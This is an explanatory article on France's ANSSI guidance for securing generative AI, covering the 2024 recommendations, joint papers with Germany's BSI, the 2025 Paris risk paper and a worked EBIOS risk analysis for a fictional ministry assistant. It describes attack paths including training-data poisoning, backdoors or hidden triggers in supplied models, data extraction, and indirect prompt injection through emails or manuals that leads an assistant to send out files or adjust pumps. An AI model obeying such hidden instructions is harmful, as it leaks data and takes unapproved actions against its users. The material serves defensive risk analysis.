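# ANSSI's guidance on securing generative AI: the 2024 recommendations, the joint work with Germany's BSI and the 2025 Paris risk paper

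## ANSSI, its four publications and the parts of a generative AI system

The Agence nationale de la sécurité des systèmes d'information (ANSSI) is France's national cybersecurity agency. Between April 2024 and August 2025 it published four documents on the security of artificial intelligence, two of them written with its German counterpart, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). Most of the advice concerns systems that run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text and generates text in reply to a query. Companies and public bodies had begun to connect these models to their own documents, mail and business software, and each connection can give an attacker a new route to sensitive data or other machines.

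### The two agencies

The French government created ANSSI by a decree of 7 July 2009, as a better-staffed successor to an earlier security directorate, according to ANSSI's *Our mission*. The agency reports to the Secretariat-General for Defence and National Security, which sits under the Prime Minister. According to ANSSI's *What we do* (2022), it is responsible for coordinating cybersecurity policy across ministries. The French state separates defensive and offensive cyber operations, and ANSSI handles only the defensive side.

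ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), its annual report, lists five missions: defending critical systems and the victims of large attacks, following the threat and the state of the art, sharing knowledge and recommendations, supporting the security community in France and abroad, and regulating organisations, products and services. In 2025 the agency had 658 staff and a budget of 44.2 million euros, excluding salaries. It also runs CERT-FR, the national incident response centre, and confirmed 1,366 incidents that year in which an attacker succeeded in acting on a victim's system. ANSSI both writes the guidance and responds to incidents, which probably explains why so much of its advice on AI is ordinary network security. The agency has regulatory powers, but the documents on AI are recommendations.

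ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into three areas: the security of AI systems, the use of AI to defend networks, and the use of AI by attackers. The four documents are about the first area. They contain little on how AI will change phishing or whether to buy an AI-based intrusion detector.

BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity authority. Kühn (2025), who works on AI at BSI, describes its work in *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* as prevention, detection and response for the state, business and society. According to Kühn, about 30 people work in two AI units at a site BSI opened on the Saarland University campus in 2021. One unit studies the security of AI, and the other develops evaluation methods and supports consumer protection.

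### The publications, 2023 to 2025

Before this series, ANSSI co-signed *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which an international group led by the British and American agencies, NCSC-UK and CISA, issued in November 2023. The guidelines address the providers of any system that uses AI and, in Kühn's summary, set out risks and remedies for each phase of the system's life. ANSSI's own work since then keeps the division into phases and adds detail for LLMs.

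The first document ANSSI published on its own about securing generative AI is *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), hereafter "the 2024 guide". Version 1.0 is dated 29 April 2024. The English translation followed on 27 September 2024, and the French text prevails where the two differ. The guide's 33 numbered pages contain 35 recommendations, R1 to R35, for developers, administrators, IT managers, security managers and users. It is meant to help public and private organisations use LLM-based tools without exposing their data or the systems around them.

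ANSSI and BSI published the report *AI Coding Assistants* on 4 October 2024. They wrote it in English for managers and software developers. It weighs the benefits of tools that generate or explain source code against their risks. ANSSI (2024) singles out the risks of shared services that developers access over the internet.

For the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, ANSSI led an international risk analysis, the Paris paper. The English edition, ANSSI's *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), has 13 numbered pages and is meant for users, operators and developers of AI systems as well as policy-makers. It covers AI in general, with LLMs as one case, and aims to give a broad overview of cyber risks rather than a complete list of vulnerabilities. Agencies from 18 other countries co-signed it. The French edition, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans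 l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), lists several French institutions as contributors, including the data protection authority CNIL and the computer science institute Inria. ANSSI's web page on AI lists the paper under 7 February 2024. The year must be a mistake, because the paper is dated February 2025 and cites a BSI publication from 2025.

ANSSI and BSI published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* on 11 August 2025. Zero trust is a security model in which no user, device or component is trusted by default and the system checks each request for access. The paper's subtitle is "Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems", according to a Universidad de los Andes catalogue entry. An AI agent is an LLM system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human input between steps. The paper is intended for system architects, operators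 and public authorities, and sets out six design principles with matching countermeasures.

This last paper was published in August 2025, according to ANSSI's list *Jointly led international publications*, and Privacy Daily reported on it that month in *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025). ANSSI's page for the paper, *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), wrongly gives the publication date as 12 May 2026. The Privacy Daily report is the origin of a second error, naming CNIL as the French co-author instead of ANSSI. CNIL contributed to the Paris paper.

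### What the 2024 guide covers

ANSSI wrote the 2024 guide with four uses of generative AI in mind: summarising documents, finding information or producing text from a body of documents, answering questions in a chatbot, and generating source code. The guide concentrates on systems that produce text, though their inputs may include images, sound or video. ANSSI says most of the recommendations also apply to image and video generators.

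The guide distinguishes between the AI model and the AI system. The model is the neural network and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The system is the whole application around the model, including the user interface, databases, filters, connections to other software and logs. ANSSI limits the guide to the system's architecture. It treats a generative AI system as first of all a standard business application, which needs the same baseline security as any other, plus measures specific to AI.

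The guide does not cover data quality (such as completeness or relevance to the business) or model performance (the accuracy or speed of answers). It also leaves out ethics, privacy, intellectual property and business secrecy, which ANSSI considers outside its expertise, and refers readers to CNIL, BSI, the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and the American standards institute NIST.

These exclusions are not strict in practice. The guide does not treat privacy as a legal subject, yet R34 tells staff not to put personal data into public AI services, and R25 proposes a filter for private details in answers. ANSSI seems to deal with leaks of any kind of information and leave to others the question of whether the organisation was entitled to hold it. On data quality, the guide covers records that an attacker has altered but not records that were wrong from the start. R24 does recommend testing the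 quality of answers before launch, but only in a single sentence and without a method.

### One query, step by step

The guide contains an example architecture, and a single query shows what each part does. Suppose that an employee asks the company's internal chatbot how much notice the company must give to end its cleaning contract, and tells it to email the answer to the facilities manager. (The case is invented; the components are ANSSI's.)

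The employee types the request into the chatbot's interface, and an input filter examines the text before it reaches the model. Under R25, this filter should block malicious queries, such as attempts to make the model disclose data, and queries with no legitimate business purpose. A question about a cleaning contract passes the filter.

The model's training data probably did not include this contract, so the system looks it up in a vector database. This database stores the company's documents as vectors, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with related meanings have similar lists. The system converts the question into a vector too, finds the passages whose vectors are closest to it, and adds them to the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents may come from inside the organisation or from a partner, so the safety of the answer depends partly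 on who could write to those sources.

The model then receives the employee's question together with the retrieved contract clauses and any formatting the system has added, and generates an answer from this text. ANSSI points out that most LLMs are non-deterministic, so the same query can produce different answers, and that they can hallucinate, which means producing false content with no basis in real data. Retrieval gives the model better material to work from, but the notice period in the answer may still differ from the one in the contract.

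To send the email, the system needs a plugin, an additional component that connects it to other software. Plugins can link an LLM to office tools, social networks and critical infrastructure such as identity management. An error or an attack can then trigger actions in those other systems as well as produce bad text on a screen. ANSSI wants a human to approve critical actions before the system takes them.

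An output filter checks the response. Under R25, it should remove details of the model's internals and any information the organisation has defined as sensitive, such as project references. It should also cap the length of the answer, since a short answer can leak less. If the plugin sends the email before the filter has checked its text, the filter protects only what the employee sees. ANSSI presents its sequence of functions as one possible option, so the designer of a real system has to decide whether the filter runs before the plugin.

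In R29, ANSSI asks for a log of the user's query, its processing before it reached the model, calls to plugins, calls for additional data, the work of the output filters and the final response. ANSSI insists on recording what the user typed separately from what the model received. If the facilities manager later gets an email with a strange link, investigators need both records to tell whether the employee asked for something odd or the odd text came from a retrieved document.

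Not every system has all these parts. A simple chatbot may have no plugins, and a translation tool may need no vector database. ANSSI uses the example to identify how an attacker could manipulate the system's behaviour, infect the system during training or extract data from it.

### Three phases and who has access in each

A generative AI system goes through three phases, and the path of a query belongs to the last. In the training phase, developers select data and use it to set the model's parameters. In the deployment phase, they integrate the model into an application and test the result. In the production phase, also called inference, users send queries to the finished system. The phases form a cycle because an organisation that wants to update its model returns to training, usually to repeat only the later steps of fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) or alignment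 (training that adjusts how the model behaves).

R1 is to take security measures in each phase, and the guide is structured accordingly. Seventeen of the 35 recommendations, R1 to R17, apply to the whole project. Four concern training, three deployment and five production. The remaining six cover special cases: source code generation, services open to the public, and AI tools that an organisation buys.

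ANSSI names users, developers, administrators and auditors among the groups with access to an AI system, and notes that different people usually have access to the training, deployment and production environments. The recommendations broadly indicate who works in each. Developers and administrators handle the training data and the model's parameters during training. ANSSI counts retraining and any change to a data set as privileged operations, which need approval and a dedicated account. During deployment, administrators install the system from dedicated workstations, and auditors look for weaknesses before launch. Ordinary users have access only in production, through the system's interface, while administrators continue to manage the components behind it.

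An organisation may train its model in a public cloud and run it on its own premises, or it may use a model trained by another company, in which case it has little control over who handled the training data. The guide therefore bases the choice of security measures on how responsibility is divided between the organisation and its suppliers. The Paris paper includes a self-assessment checklist in which ANSSI advises organisations to ask who has access to the AI system during each phase of its life.

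A trained LLM can reproduce parts of the text it learned from, so ANSSI advises assuming that anyone who can query the model could potentially access its training data. An employee who has an account only in production, and no access to the training environment, may still be able to extract some of that data.

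## How the risk analysis is done

In the 2024 guide, ANSSI makes the security measures for an AI system depend on how sensitive the data is in each phase, how important the system is to the organisation's work, which tasks outside companies carry out, and how exposed the system is. In R14, for example, it recommends a cloud host with ANSSI's security qualification when the data is sensitive, when the effect on the business is critical, or when the organisation does not trust the users. A hospital assistant that answers questions about the canteen menu needs little beyond ordinary IT security. If the hospital later gives the same assistant access to medical files, it has to redo the analysis.

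In the Paris paper, ANSSI advises organisations to base a system's level of autonomy on the risk analysis, the business need and the importance of the system's actions. For sensitive uses, the organisation also needs a system it can audit and whose results it can explain, which could rule out some products.

ANSSI wants the analysis to begin before training because some decisions are hard to undo later. A model inherits the sensitivity of its training data, and ANSSI says the structure of neural networks makes it impossible to apply users' access rights to that data. If a team discovers after training that the data included salary files, it must either limit the whole model to people who may see salaries or retrain it without the files. An organisation buying a finished model can still do the analysis before it chooses a supplier and connects its own documents.

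### R1 and the five questions of R2

Under R1, ANSSI wants an organisation to consider subcontractors and every connection between the AI system and other applications, inside or outside the organisation, when it chooses security measures for each phase. For the minimum level, R1 refers to ANSSI's general IT hygiene guide, which has 42 measures and was not written for AI.

R2 is the risk analysis itself. Put as questions, its five points are:

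- What is connected to the model, including software libraries, data sources and other applications?
- Which parts of the system will process the organisation's data, especially the data in users' queries?
- Who is responsible for each phase, and what will subcontractors do?
- What could happen, directly and indirectly, if the model gives users an incorrect or malicious answer?
- How secure is the training data?

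The question about queries is easy to overlook. When an employee pastes a confidential letter into a chatbot, the letter enters the interface, the input filter, the model's memory and probably the logs, so all of these need the same protection as the letter.

The question about answers covers incorrect ones, which can do damage even without an attacker. A hallucinated deadline, for example, can do damage directly if an employee relies on it, or indirectly if another application uses the answer automatically. ANSSI gives the example of a malicious link that ends up in content generated for another application.

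R2 gives no method for scoring the answers, but ANSSI suggests its own general method, EBIOS Risk Manager, as one option. To use it, a team first needs some idea of what attackers do to AI systems.

### Attack categories and attack paths

ANSSI takes three categories of attack from a taxonomy by CNIL. In a manipulation attack, malicious queries make a system in production give unexpected answers, take dangerous actions or stop working. In an infection attack, the attacker alters the training data or inserts a backdoor during training. An exfiltration attack steals information from a system in production, such as training data, user data or the model's parameters.

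The guide also has a diagram with six numbered attack paths:

1. The attacker alters a data source before training, so that the finished model misbehaves later, for example when it receives a particular query.
2. The attacker enters the development environment and inserts a backdoor, by changing the model's parameters or the configuration of another component.
3. The attacker gains access to an outside testing service and sends false or malicious results back before deployment.
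4. The attacker queries the finished system to extract training data or other users' queries, or to put it out of service.
5. The attacker controls an outside resource that the system consults, and supplies malicious content that the model includes in its answer, such as a link to a hostile website.
6. The attacker gains access to a plugin and injects commands when the system acts on another application, for example by adding malicious code to an email that the system has generated.

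Not all the paths fit the three categories. Paths 1 and 2 are infection attacks, and path 4 is exfiltration or manipulation, depending on the attacker's aim. Path 3 falls outside the categories because it takes place between training and production. Paths 5 and 6 are closest to manipulation, but ANSSI defines manipulation as the use of malicious queries, and in these paths the person typing the query may be an innocent employee. A team that used only the three categories as a checklist could miss half of the paths in the diagram.

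Each attack compromises at least one of four security needs. Confidentiality means keeping training data, queries, parameters and internal documents from people who should not see them. Integrity means nobody can change the system's behaviour unexpectedly, whether through the model, its training data, a script or an outside library. Availability means the system keeps working at its normal performance. Traceability means investigators can explain what the system did and establish who was responsible. Attackers rarely target traceability for its own sake, but an organisation without it may be unable to find the cause of an incident or repair the damage.

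The Paris paper has its own three categories: poisoning, extraction and evasion. Poisoning roughly matches infection, extraction matches exfiltration, and evasion matches manipulation, though the boundaries differ.

ANSSI defines poisoning as altering training data or model parameters, with no limit on when this happens. An intruder who edits a model file on a production server is therefore poisoning the model. This is not infection in the 2024 guide's sense, which applies only during training. A backdoor inserted into a configuration file during training counts as infection but not poisoning, because it alters neither training data nor parameters.

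Evasion means altering input data to change how the system works. This definition applies to a chatbot, and also to a camera system that fails to recognise a person wearing a patterned shirt. It is wide enough to include indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a document, but the Paris paper discusses that attack under lateral movement, where an attacker moves from one compromised system to others connected to it. The difference between extraction and exfiltration is smaller. The 2024 guide lists user data among the things an attacker may steal, and the Paris paper lists the system's configuration, but the paper's list only gives examples.

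An organisation that works from both documents will do better to record what the attacker changes, and when, than to rely on a label.

### The five workshops of EBIOS Risk Manager

EBIOS Risk Manager is a risk analysis method for any kind of digital system. ANSSI publishes it with Club EBIOS, an association of experts and organisations. The English edition is *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019). The French edition, *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2024), keeps the same five workshops and aligns the method with the international standard ISO 27005:2022.

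Under this method, the organisation addresses common risks, including accidents, by checking that it complies with a baseline of standards and good practice. For deliberate, targeted attacks, it builds scenarios of how a particular attacker could reach a particular goal. Later workshops use the results of earlier ones.

| Workshop | What the team starts with | What the team produces |
|---|---|---|
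| 1. Scope and security baseline | The system's purpose, a map of the IT, the applicable standards | Five to ten assets to protect and the components behind them; harmful events with a severity score; gaps in the baseline |
| 2. Risk origins | The assets from workshop 1, information on current threats | Three to six pairs of an attacker and a goal |
| 3. Strategic scenarios | The harmful events, the pairs, a map of partners and suppliers | The most dangerous partners; one to three attack paths for each pair; measures for suppliers |
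| 4. Operational scenarios | The attack paths, the baseline, a technical map | Each attack in steps, with a likelihood score |
| 5. Risk treatment | All the scenarios, the baseline and the measures so far | A ranking of risks, a treatment plan, the remaining risks and a schedule for review |

By ANSSI's suggested durations, the meetings take about three to seven and a half working days, not counting preparation and writing up. Managers attend the opening and closing workshops because a manager has to accept the remaining risk. Workshop 4 is mostly for security and IT staff.

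Severity is based on the harmful events identified in workshop 1, which ANSSI calls feared events. The team finds them by asking what would happen if an asset lost its confidentiality, integrity, availability or traceability, the same four needs as in the 2024 guide. ANSSI's running example is a vaccine maker. Its severity scale goes from G1, where the company recovers without much trouble, to G4, where its survival is in doubt. A leak of research data rates G3, and a week without vaccine production at the peak of an epidemic rates G4.

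Likelihood comes from workshop 4 and has a scale from V1, "rather unlikely", to V4, "nearly certain". The team breaks an attack into small steps, such as sending a booby-trapped email or moving to another network, and scores the attacker's chance of success at each one. The method sheets that accompany ANSSI's *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019) give percentages as a guide: over 90% for a score of 4, over 60% for 3, over 20% for 2 and under 20% for 1. They combine the steps with a simple rule:

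*score so far = the lower of (this step's score, the best score so far among the steps that lead to it)*

An attack is thus as likely as its hardest step. If several paths lead to the same point, the team assumes that the attacker takes the easiest. A more detailed variant also scores the technical difficulty of each step, which can change the result by a level. For example, the theft of the vaccine company's research is rated V3 under the simple rule and V2 under the detailed variant.

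In ANSSI's method, the team places each scenario on a grid by its severity and likelihood, and the organisation decides which parts of the grid it can accept. ANSSI recommends three classes of risk. A low risk needs no action, and a moderate one needs monitoring and gradual improvement. If a risk is high, the organisation must reduce it soon or give up all or part of the activity. For the vaccine company, theft of research through its IT provider has a severity of 3 and a likelihood of 4, and sabotage of production has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2. The method does not multiply these scores or use any other formula to rank the scenarios, so the managers have to decide which is worse.

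### How suppliers and hosts change the risks

A generative AI system often involves at least three parties: the organisation that uses it, the company that hosts it and the company that trained the model. In EBIOS, ANSSI classes a component as a supporting asset if the party that commissioned the study is responsible for it, and as a stakeholder if another party is. A team can examine its own server step by step in workshop 4. It usually knows much less about a supplier's training environment, so it assesses the supplier in workshop 3, mostly with a general score.

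The score, which ANSSI calls the threat level, has a formula:

*threat level = (dependency × penetration) / (cyber maturity × trust)*

Each factor is scored from 1 to 4. Dependency is how much the organisation needs the supplier, and penetration is how far the supplier can get into the organisation's systems. Maturity is the quality of the supplier's own security, and trust is how well the supplier's intentions match the organisation's. The vaccine company's IT provider scores 3 for dependency, 4 for penetration, 2 for maturity and 2 for trust, which gives (3 × 4) / (2 × 2) = 3, above the company's danger threshold of 2.5.

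The formula works well for a hosting company, which gets the highest penetration score if it has physical access to the server rooms or administrator access to infrastructure such as storage and hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines). But the formula can mislead when applied to a model supplier. If an organisation downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the supplier has no account and no network connection, so its penetration score is 1. With a dependency of 3, a maturity of 3 and a trust of 2, the threat level is 0.5. This puts the supplier in the "watch zone" on the vaccine company's thresholds, and the team may leave it out of the scenarios. However, the model will read every document the organisation gives it. If the team scores what the model can reach instead of what the supplier's staff can reach, penetration rises to 3 and the threat level to 1.5, which is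 high enough to include the supplier in the scenarios. ANSSI encourages teams to adapt the criteria, and this adaptation seems necessary for AI.

Each division of work exchanges some risks for others:

- An organisation that trains its own model must guard against paths 1 and 2 itself, but it knows what data went in.
- If it hires a provider to do the training, the provider holds the training data. ANSSI advises checking the provider's encryption, its separation of customers and its deletion of data when it reassigns the machines.
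- If it takes a finished model, it has no training environment to protect, but an untrusted supplier could have trained the model to misbehave on a particular query. ANSSI proposes auditing the model or keeping it away from critical applications.
- If it uses a model on somebody else's servers, its queries and retrieved documents also leave the building.

The severity of an incident hardly changes under any of these arrangements. If a host leaks a ministry's files, a contract can entitle the ministry to compensation or early warning, but the files are no longer secret.

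A supplier can also refuse to cooperate. In ANSSI's vaccine example, the IT provider resists the new security measures because they would change how it works, and the managers still rate the risk as high. They then consider buying a stake in the provider or replacing it. Few organisations could buy a stake in a large AI developer, so their realistic options with a model supplier are to switch to another, connect the model to fewer systems, or accept the risk.

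### An example: the ministry's assistant

A ministry wants an assistant that answers staff questions from internal files and can read and send email for them. It will use a finished model from an outside supplier and run it on a hosting company's servers. The ministry's IT department will build the document search, the filters and the email plugin. (The case and all its scores are fictional.)

The team works through R2 before it chooses the model. It finds that the assistant needs connections to the file store and the mail server. Employees will put personal matters into their queries, so the query log will be as sensitive as the files. The supplier is responsible for the model, the host for the servers and the ministry for everything else. A wrong answer could lead an employee to apply a rule that does not exist, and a malicious answer could be emailed in the ministry's name. The ministry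 knows little about the training data and cannot do much to protect it.

In workshop 1, the team chooses three assets: unpublished policy files, personnel records and official correspondence. It rates a leak of the policy files to a foreign government at severity 3. It gives a 2 to an employee reading a colleague's personnel record, and also to someone applying a rule that the assistant invented. A day without the assistant gets a 1, because staff can search the files by hand. When the team checks the baseline, it finds a gap: the planned search tool would use a single account that can open every file in the ministry.

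The team keeps three pairs in workshop 2: a foreign intelligence service that wants the policy files, an employee curious about colleagues, and a user who wants to disrupt the service. It drops an activist who wants to embarrass the ministry with absurd chatbot answers, because the assistant is not open to the public.

For workshop 3, the team takes the intelligence service's point of view. The service could break into the host and copy the files, or infiltrate the model supplier and plant a hidden trigger. Because the assistant reads incoming mail, the service could also hide instructions for the model in an email to an employee. This last path is a variant of path 5. It needs no access to any supplier, and anyone who can email the ministry could use it.

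Workshop 4 breaks the email attack into five steps:

1. Find an employee's address: 4.
2. Get the email past the spam filter and into the assistant: 4.
3. Make the model follow the hidden instructions: 3.
4. Have the assistant find the policy files, using the account that can open everything: 4.
5. Have it send them to an outside address: 4.

The lowest score is 3, so the likelihood is V3.

In workshop 5, the ministry decides that a risk is high if its severity and likelihood are both at least 3, low if both are at most 2, and moderate otherwise. The email attack is therefore a high risk. The team proposes requiring an employee to approve every message to an outside address. This lowers the rating of the last step from 4 to 2, and no further, because a busy employee may approve a message without reading it properly. The likelihood of the attack falls to V2, but its severity stays at 3 because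 the leaked files would be the same, so the risk becomes moderate.

The team also adds the risk that the model invents a rule, which involves no attacker. ANSSI's 2024 edition allows unintentional risks to go on the same grid as attacks. Within each class, the ministry puts the most likely risks at the top.

**Illustrative ranking for a fictional ministry (scores before treatment)**

| Rank | Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Level | Treatment |
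|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send policy files outside | 3 | 3 | High | An employee approves each outside message; no launch before this works |
| 2 | An employee asks for a colleague's personnel record and gets it | 2 | 4 | Moderate | Search only the files that the employee may open |
| 3 | The model invents a rule and an employee applies it | 2 | 3 | Moderate | Show the source passage next to the answer; measure errors before launch |
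| 4 | An intruder at the host copies the files | 3 | 2 | Moderate | Choose a qualified host; require prompt notice of incidents |
| 5 | The supplier's model contains a hidden trigger | 3 | 1 | Moderate | Keep the model away from critical tasks; test each new version |
| 6 | A user overloads the assistant | 1 | 2 | Low | Accept; staff search the files by hand |

### What the likelihood score can mean

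The likelihood column is the weakest part of this ranking. Insurers can price car theft from years of claims, but the ministry has no comparable record of attacks on assistants like its own. Its model may also follow a hidden instruction one day and ignore the same instruction the next.

According to ANSSI, the likelihood score in EBIOS estimates the chance that an attack would succeed if somebody attempted it, not the probability that somebody will attempt it. The team considers whether anybody would want to try in workshop 2, where it selects attackers by their motivation, resources and recent activity. Scoring likelihood this way removes much of the need for incident statistics, although a team with poor information about attackers can still choose the wrong pairs of attacker and objective.

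A team can test an attack's chance of success, even against a model that varies its answers, as long as the team decides what counts as an attempt. If an instruction hidden in an email works 5% of the time, a single email scores 1. If the attacker sends fifty such emails and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is about 92%, which scores 4. The second figure applies to an attacker who can keep trying. ANSSI scores ordinary phishing the same way, by the chance that at least one targeted employee clicks. These tests cover only attacks the testers thought of, so a good result is little evidence that the model would resist a new technique.

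Analysts therefore have to rely on expert judgement, and ANSSI's guidance on making it is out of date for this purpose. The 2019 method sheets list factors that make a step easier or harder, such as the number of services exposed to the internet, staff training on phishing and unhappy contractors. None of these factors concerns whether a model will follow instructions in a document, so two competent teams could easily score that step differently.

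ANSSI warns that the rule for combining steps overestimates the likelihood of long attacks of about ten steps, and suggests lowering the result by one level. That may be too little. Ten independent steps with a 70% chance each have a joint chance of about 3%, but the rule scores them 3, and the correction lowers this only to 2. The rule also doesn't account for the combined effect of two barriers. If the ministry adds a better input filter that lowers the third step to 2, the overall likelihood remains V2, because employee approval had already lowered it to that level. Yet if each barrier independently lets 40% of attacks through, the two together let through 16%, which is a score of 1. ANSSI recommends filters as part of defence in depth, but a team that follows the scores too closely could conclude that they are a waste of money.

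ANSSI's general defence of the method is that the scores are meant to help people decide. It calls likelihood a decision-making indicator and says that "probability" here does not have its mathematical meaning. The ministry example partly supports this defence. The team learned that any outsider can send text to the model and that one account can open every file, and it would have learned both even if the scores had been quite different. The team also learned from the scenarios which step to block.

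The defence is less convincing when an organisation uses a low score to accept a risk. The hidden trigger in the supplier's model is rated V1 for likelihood mainly because nobody at the ministry knows how to find one. The ministry can judge severity more easily because it knows what its own files contain. It would therefore be safer to assume that the trigger exists and limit what the model can reach. ANSSI takes a similar approach in R9, which forbids an AI system to carry out critical actions automatically, however unlikely an attack seems.

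Scores also go out of date. For a system that needs security accreditation, ANSSI's usual review interval is one year for the operational scenarios and three years for the whole study, with an earlier update if the system or its suppliers change significantly. A supplier may replace its model several times a year. The ministry should count each replacement as a significant change and resend its fifty test emails.

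## The international risk paper for the 2025 Paris summit

ANSSI's Paris paper applies the risk-based approach to AI as a whole, and 19 foreign agencies signed it. It had to be fairly general for so many agencies to sign it, which explains much of its usefulness and most of its weaknesses.

### How ANSSI produced the paper

ANSSI first consulted several public and private organisations with experience of AI, according to its press release *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). It presented the paper on 7 February 2025 at a scientific event organised by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, three days before government leaders met.

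The French edition, ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA* (2025), credits five French institutions: CNIL; Inria; LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory; PEReN, a centre of expertise in digital regulation; and AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency. ANSSI does not say who wrote what. CNIL probably contributed to the checklist, because it has several items on personal data, a subject the 2024 guide mostly leaves to others.

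Nineteen foreign agencies from 18 countries co-signed the English edition. Two are Dutch, the cybersecurity centre NCSC-NL and the intelligence service AIVD. Twelve of the countries are EU members, and the others are Canada, India, Norway, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. South Korea's signatory, NIS, is also an intelligence service.

Signing the paper created no obligations. The agencies offer the text only as a contribution to discussion and accept no liability for damage from its use, according to ANSSI's disclaimer.

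### The paper and the summit declaration

No American agency signed the paper, although it builds on the November 2023 guidelines that CISA had helped to lead. The United States also stayed out of the summit's political declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Comparing the two lists gives four groups:

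| | Signed the declaration | Did not sign the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| **Published or co-signed the paper** | France and 17 others, including Canada, Germany, India and Italy | United Kingdom |
| **Did not sign the paper** | Australia, China, Japan and New Zealand, among others | United States, among others |

The British government refused to sign the declaration because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson said in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* that Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. The spokesperson did not name the cybersecurity agreement, but it may well be the Paris paper.

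Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign the declaration. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the declaration's language on diversity and inclusivity was part of the reason. ANSSI does not say why no American agencies signed the paper. The reason should not be inferred from the US position on the declaration, since Britain signed only the paper and Japan only the declaration.

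### Supply chains and opaque models

The agencies describe three pillars of AI supply chains: computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Different companies may be responsible for each, and their security can vary a lot. A bank might rent processors from a cloud company, download a model from a developer and buy customer data from a broker. If the broker has poor security, choosing the cloud company carefully does little to protect the data the bank buys.

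One company can also supply more than one pillar. For example, the cloud company that hosts the bank's system may also have trained the model. The bank then has fewer suppliers to check, but an intruder at that company could reach both the model and the machines that run it.

Opacity makes these problems harder to investigate. The agencies call many AI systems "black boxes" because nobody can easily explain why they produced a particular result. If the bank's system starts approving bad loans, the cause could be altered data, a faulty update, an intruder or an ordinary model error. Investigators can often trace a fault in conventional software to a line of code, but they may find nothing comparable in a neural network.

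In the press release, ANSSI says more explicitly than the paper does that an organisation should design its IT so that it can manage without the AI component for a long time. A security investigation may not be able to restore trust in the component quickly. The bank would therefore need to keep enough loan officers who can still assess an application themselves.

### The five risk scenarios

The paper's five scenarios are short, and the order in which they appear is not a ranking. Some of the details below are illustrations.

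In the **compromised hosting** scenario, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that hosts or manages the AI system by exploiting a common technical, organisational or human weakness. For example, an attacker who steals an administrator's password could log in to the server that runs the model and copy the data, change the system's settings or switch it off, all without any knowledge of AI. The agencies call the scenario plausible and critical. They want organisations to consider it throughout the system's life, because a break-in would expose training data in one phase and users' queries in another.

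In a **supply chain attack**, the attacker exploits a weakness at a supplier, such as a provider of software libraries, pre-trained models or services. The agencies' example is an open-source library inside a larger software framework. A developer who installs the framework also installs the library, perhaps without noticing. If an attacker has altered the library, the malicious code runs inside the AI system, even if the developer's own servers were secure until then.

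Attackers can move laterally through the connections that AI systems often have to other systems. The paper gives the example of indirect prompt injection, which could make the AI system send out confidential information or execute a command. The agencies consider the risk especially serious when the connected system is industrial. If a water company's maintenance assistant reads suppliers' manuals and can also adjust pumps, a sentence hidden in a manual could change the water pressure.

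The **human and organisational failure** scenario needs no attacker. Untrained staff rely too much on automation and fail to notice when the system behaves strangely. Shadow AI, the use of public AI services without the IT department's approval, adds the risk of leaks and regulatory breaches. Over time, the organisation may become so dependent on AI that people can no longer take over when it fails. The agencies see the greatest danger in highly automated critical activities, such as those at industrial sites.

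An attacker can make an AI system give wrong answers by altering a database that developers use to train its model. In the press release, ANSSI gives the hypothetical example of a secure warehouse with an AI camera system. After the attack, the system treats anyone in clothes of a certain colour as not suspicious, so the alarm stays silent when they enter. The agencies note that this kind of attack, known as poisoning, takes considerable effort, but they consider it particularly dangerous when a system classifies medical or security images.

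Extraction and evasion, two of the attack categories the paper lists, have no scenario of their own, although an injected instruction can also extract data. ANSSI's press release describes a spy getting a vaccine formula out of a pharmaceutical company's AI system (extraction) and a fraudster altering the details of a bank transfer so that an AI fraud detector lets it through (evasion). An organisation that builds its risk analysis on the five scenarios should add extraction and evasion. The last scenario's title is also broader than its content, which leaves out wrong answers that a model gives without being attacked. The agencies mention such errors only when they discuss human approval.

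### Six guidelines, starting with autonomy

Before the guidelines themselves, the agencies advise organisations to analyse how sensitive the intended use is. They then recommend six practices for users, operators and developers:

1. Adjust the system's autonomy to the risk analysis, the business need and the importance of its actions, with human approval where necessary.
2. Map the supply chain, including hardware, software and the origin and processing of data.
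3. Keep track of connections to other systems, and keep only those that the use requires.
4. Monitor and maintain the system continuously.
5. Set up a process for anticipating new threats and major changes in technology and regulation.
6. Train staff, including executives.

The guideline on autonomy most directly affects how much damage an attack can do. The water company could let its assistant recommend a pump setting, prepare the change for an operator to approve, or make the change itself. With the same hidden sentence in the manual, an attacker also has to fool an engineer if the assistant can only recommend a setting, but an assistant acting alone may change the pressure before anyone notices.

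The agencies point out that human approval helps with both cyber risks and hallucinations. It can catch mistakes unrelated to an attack, so a company that cannot estimate how likely an injection is may still have good reason to pay for an operator's time.

The three criteria can conflict. Full automation may best meet the business need even where the risk analysis supports requiring approval for every action, and the agencies do not say which criterion should prevail. R9 of the 2024 guide forbids automatic critical actions, while the paper's checklist only advises limiting them, perhaps because the checklist also has to suit AI systems that are more predictable than LLMs.

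As in the ministry example, an operator may approve a recommendation without reading it properly. The operator therefore needs the training in guideline 6 and an independent way to check the recommendation, such as the pump's readings.

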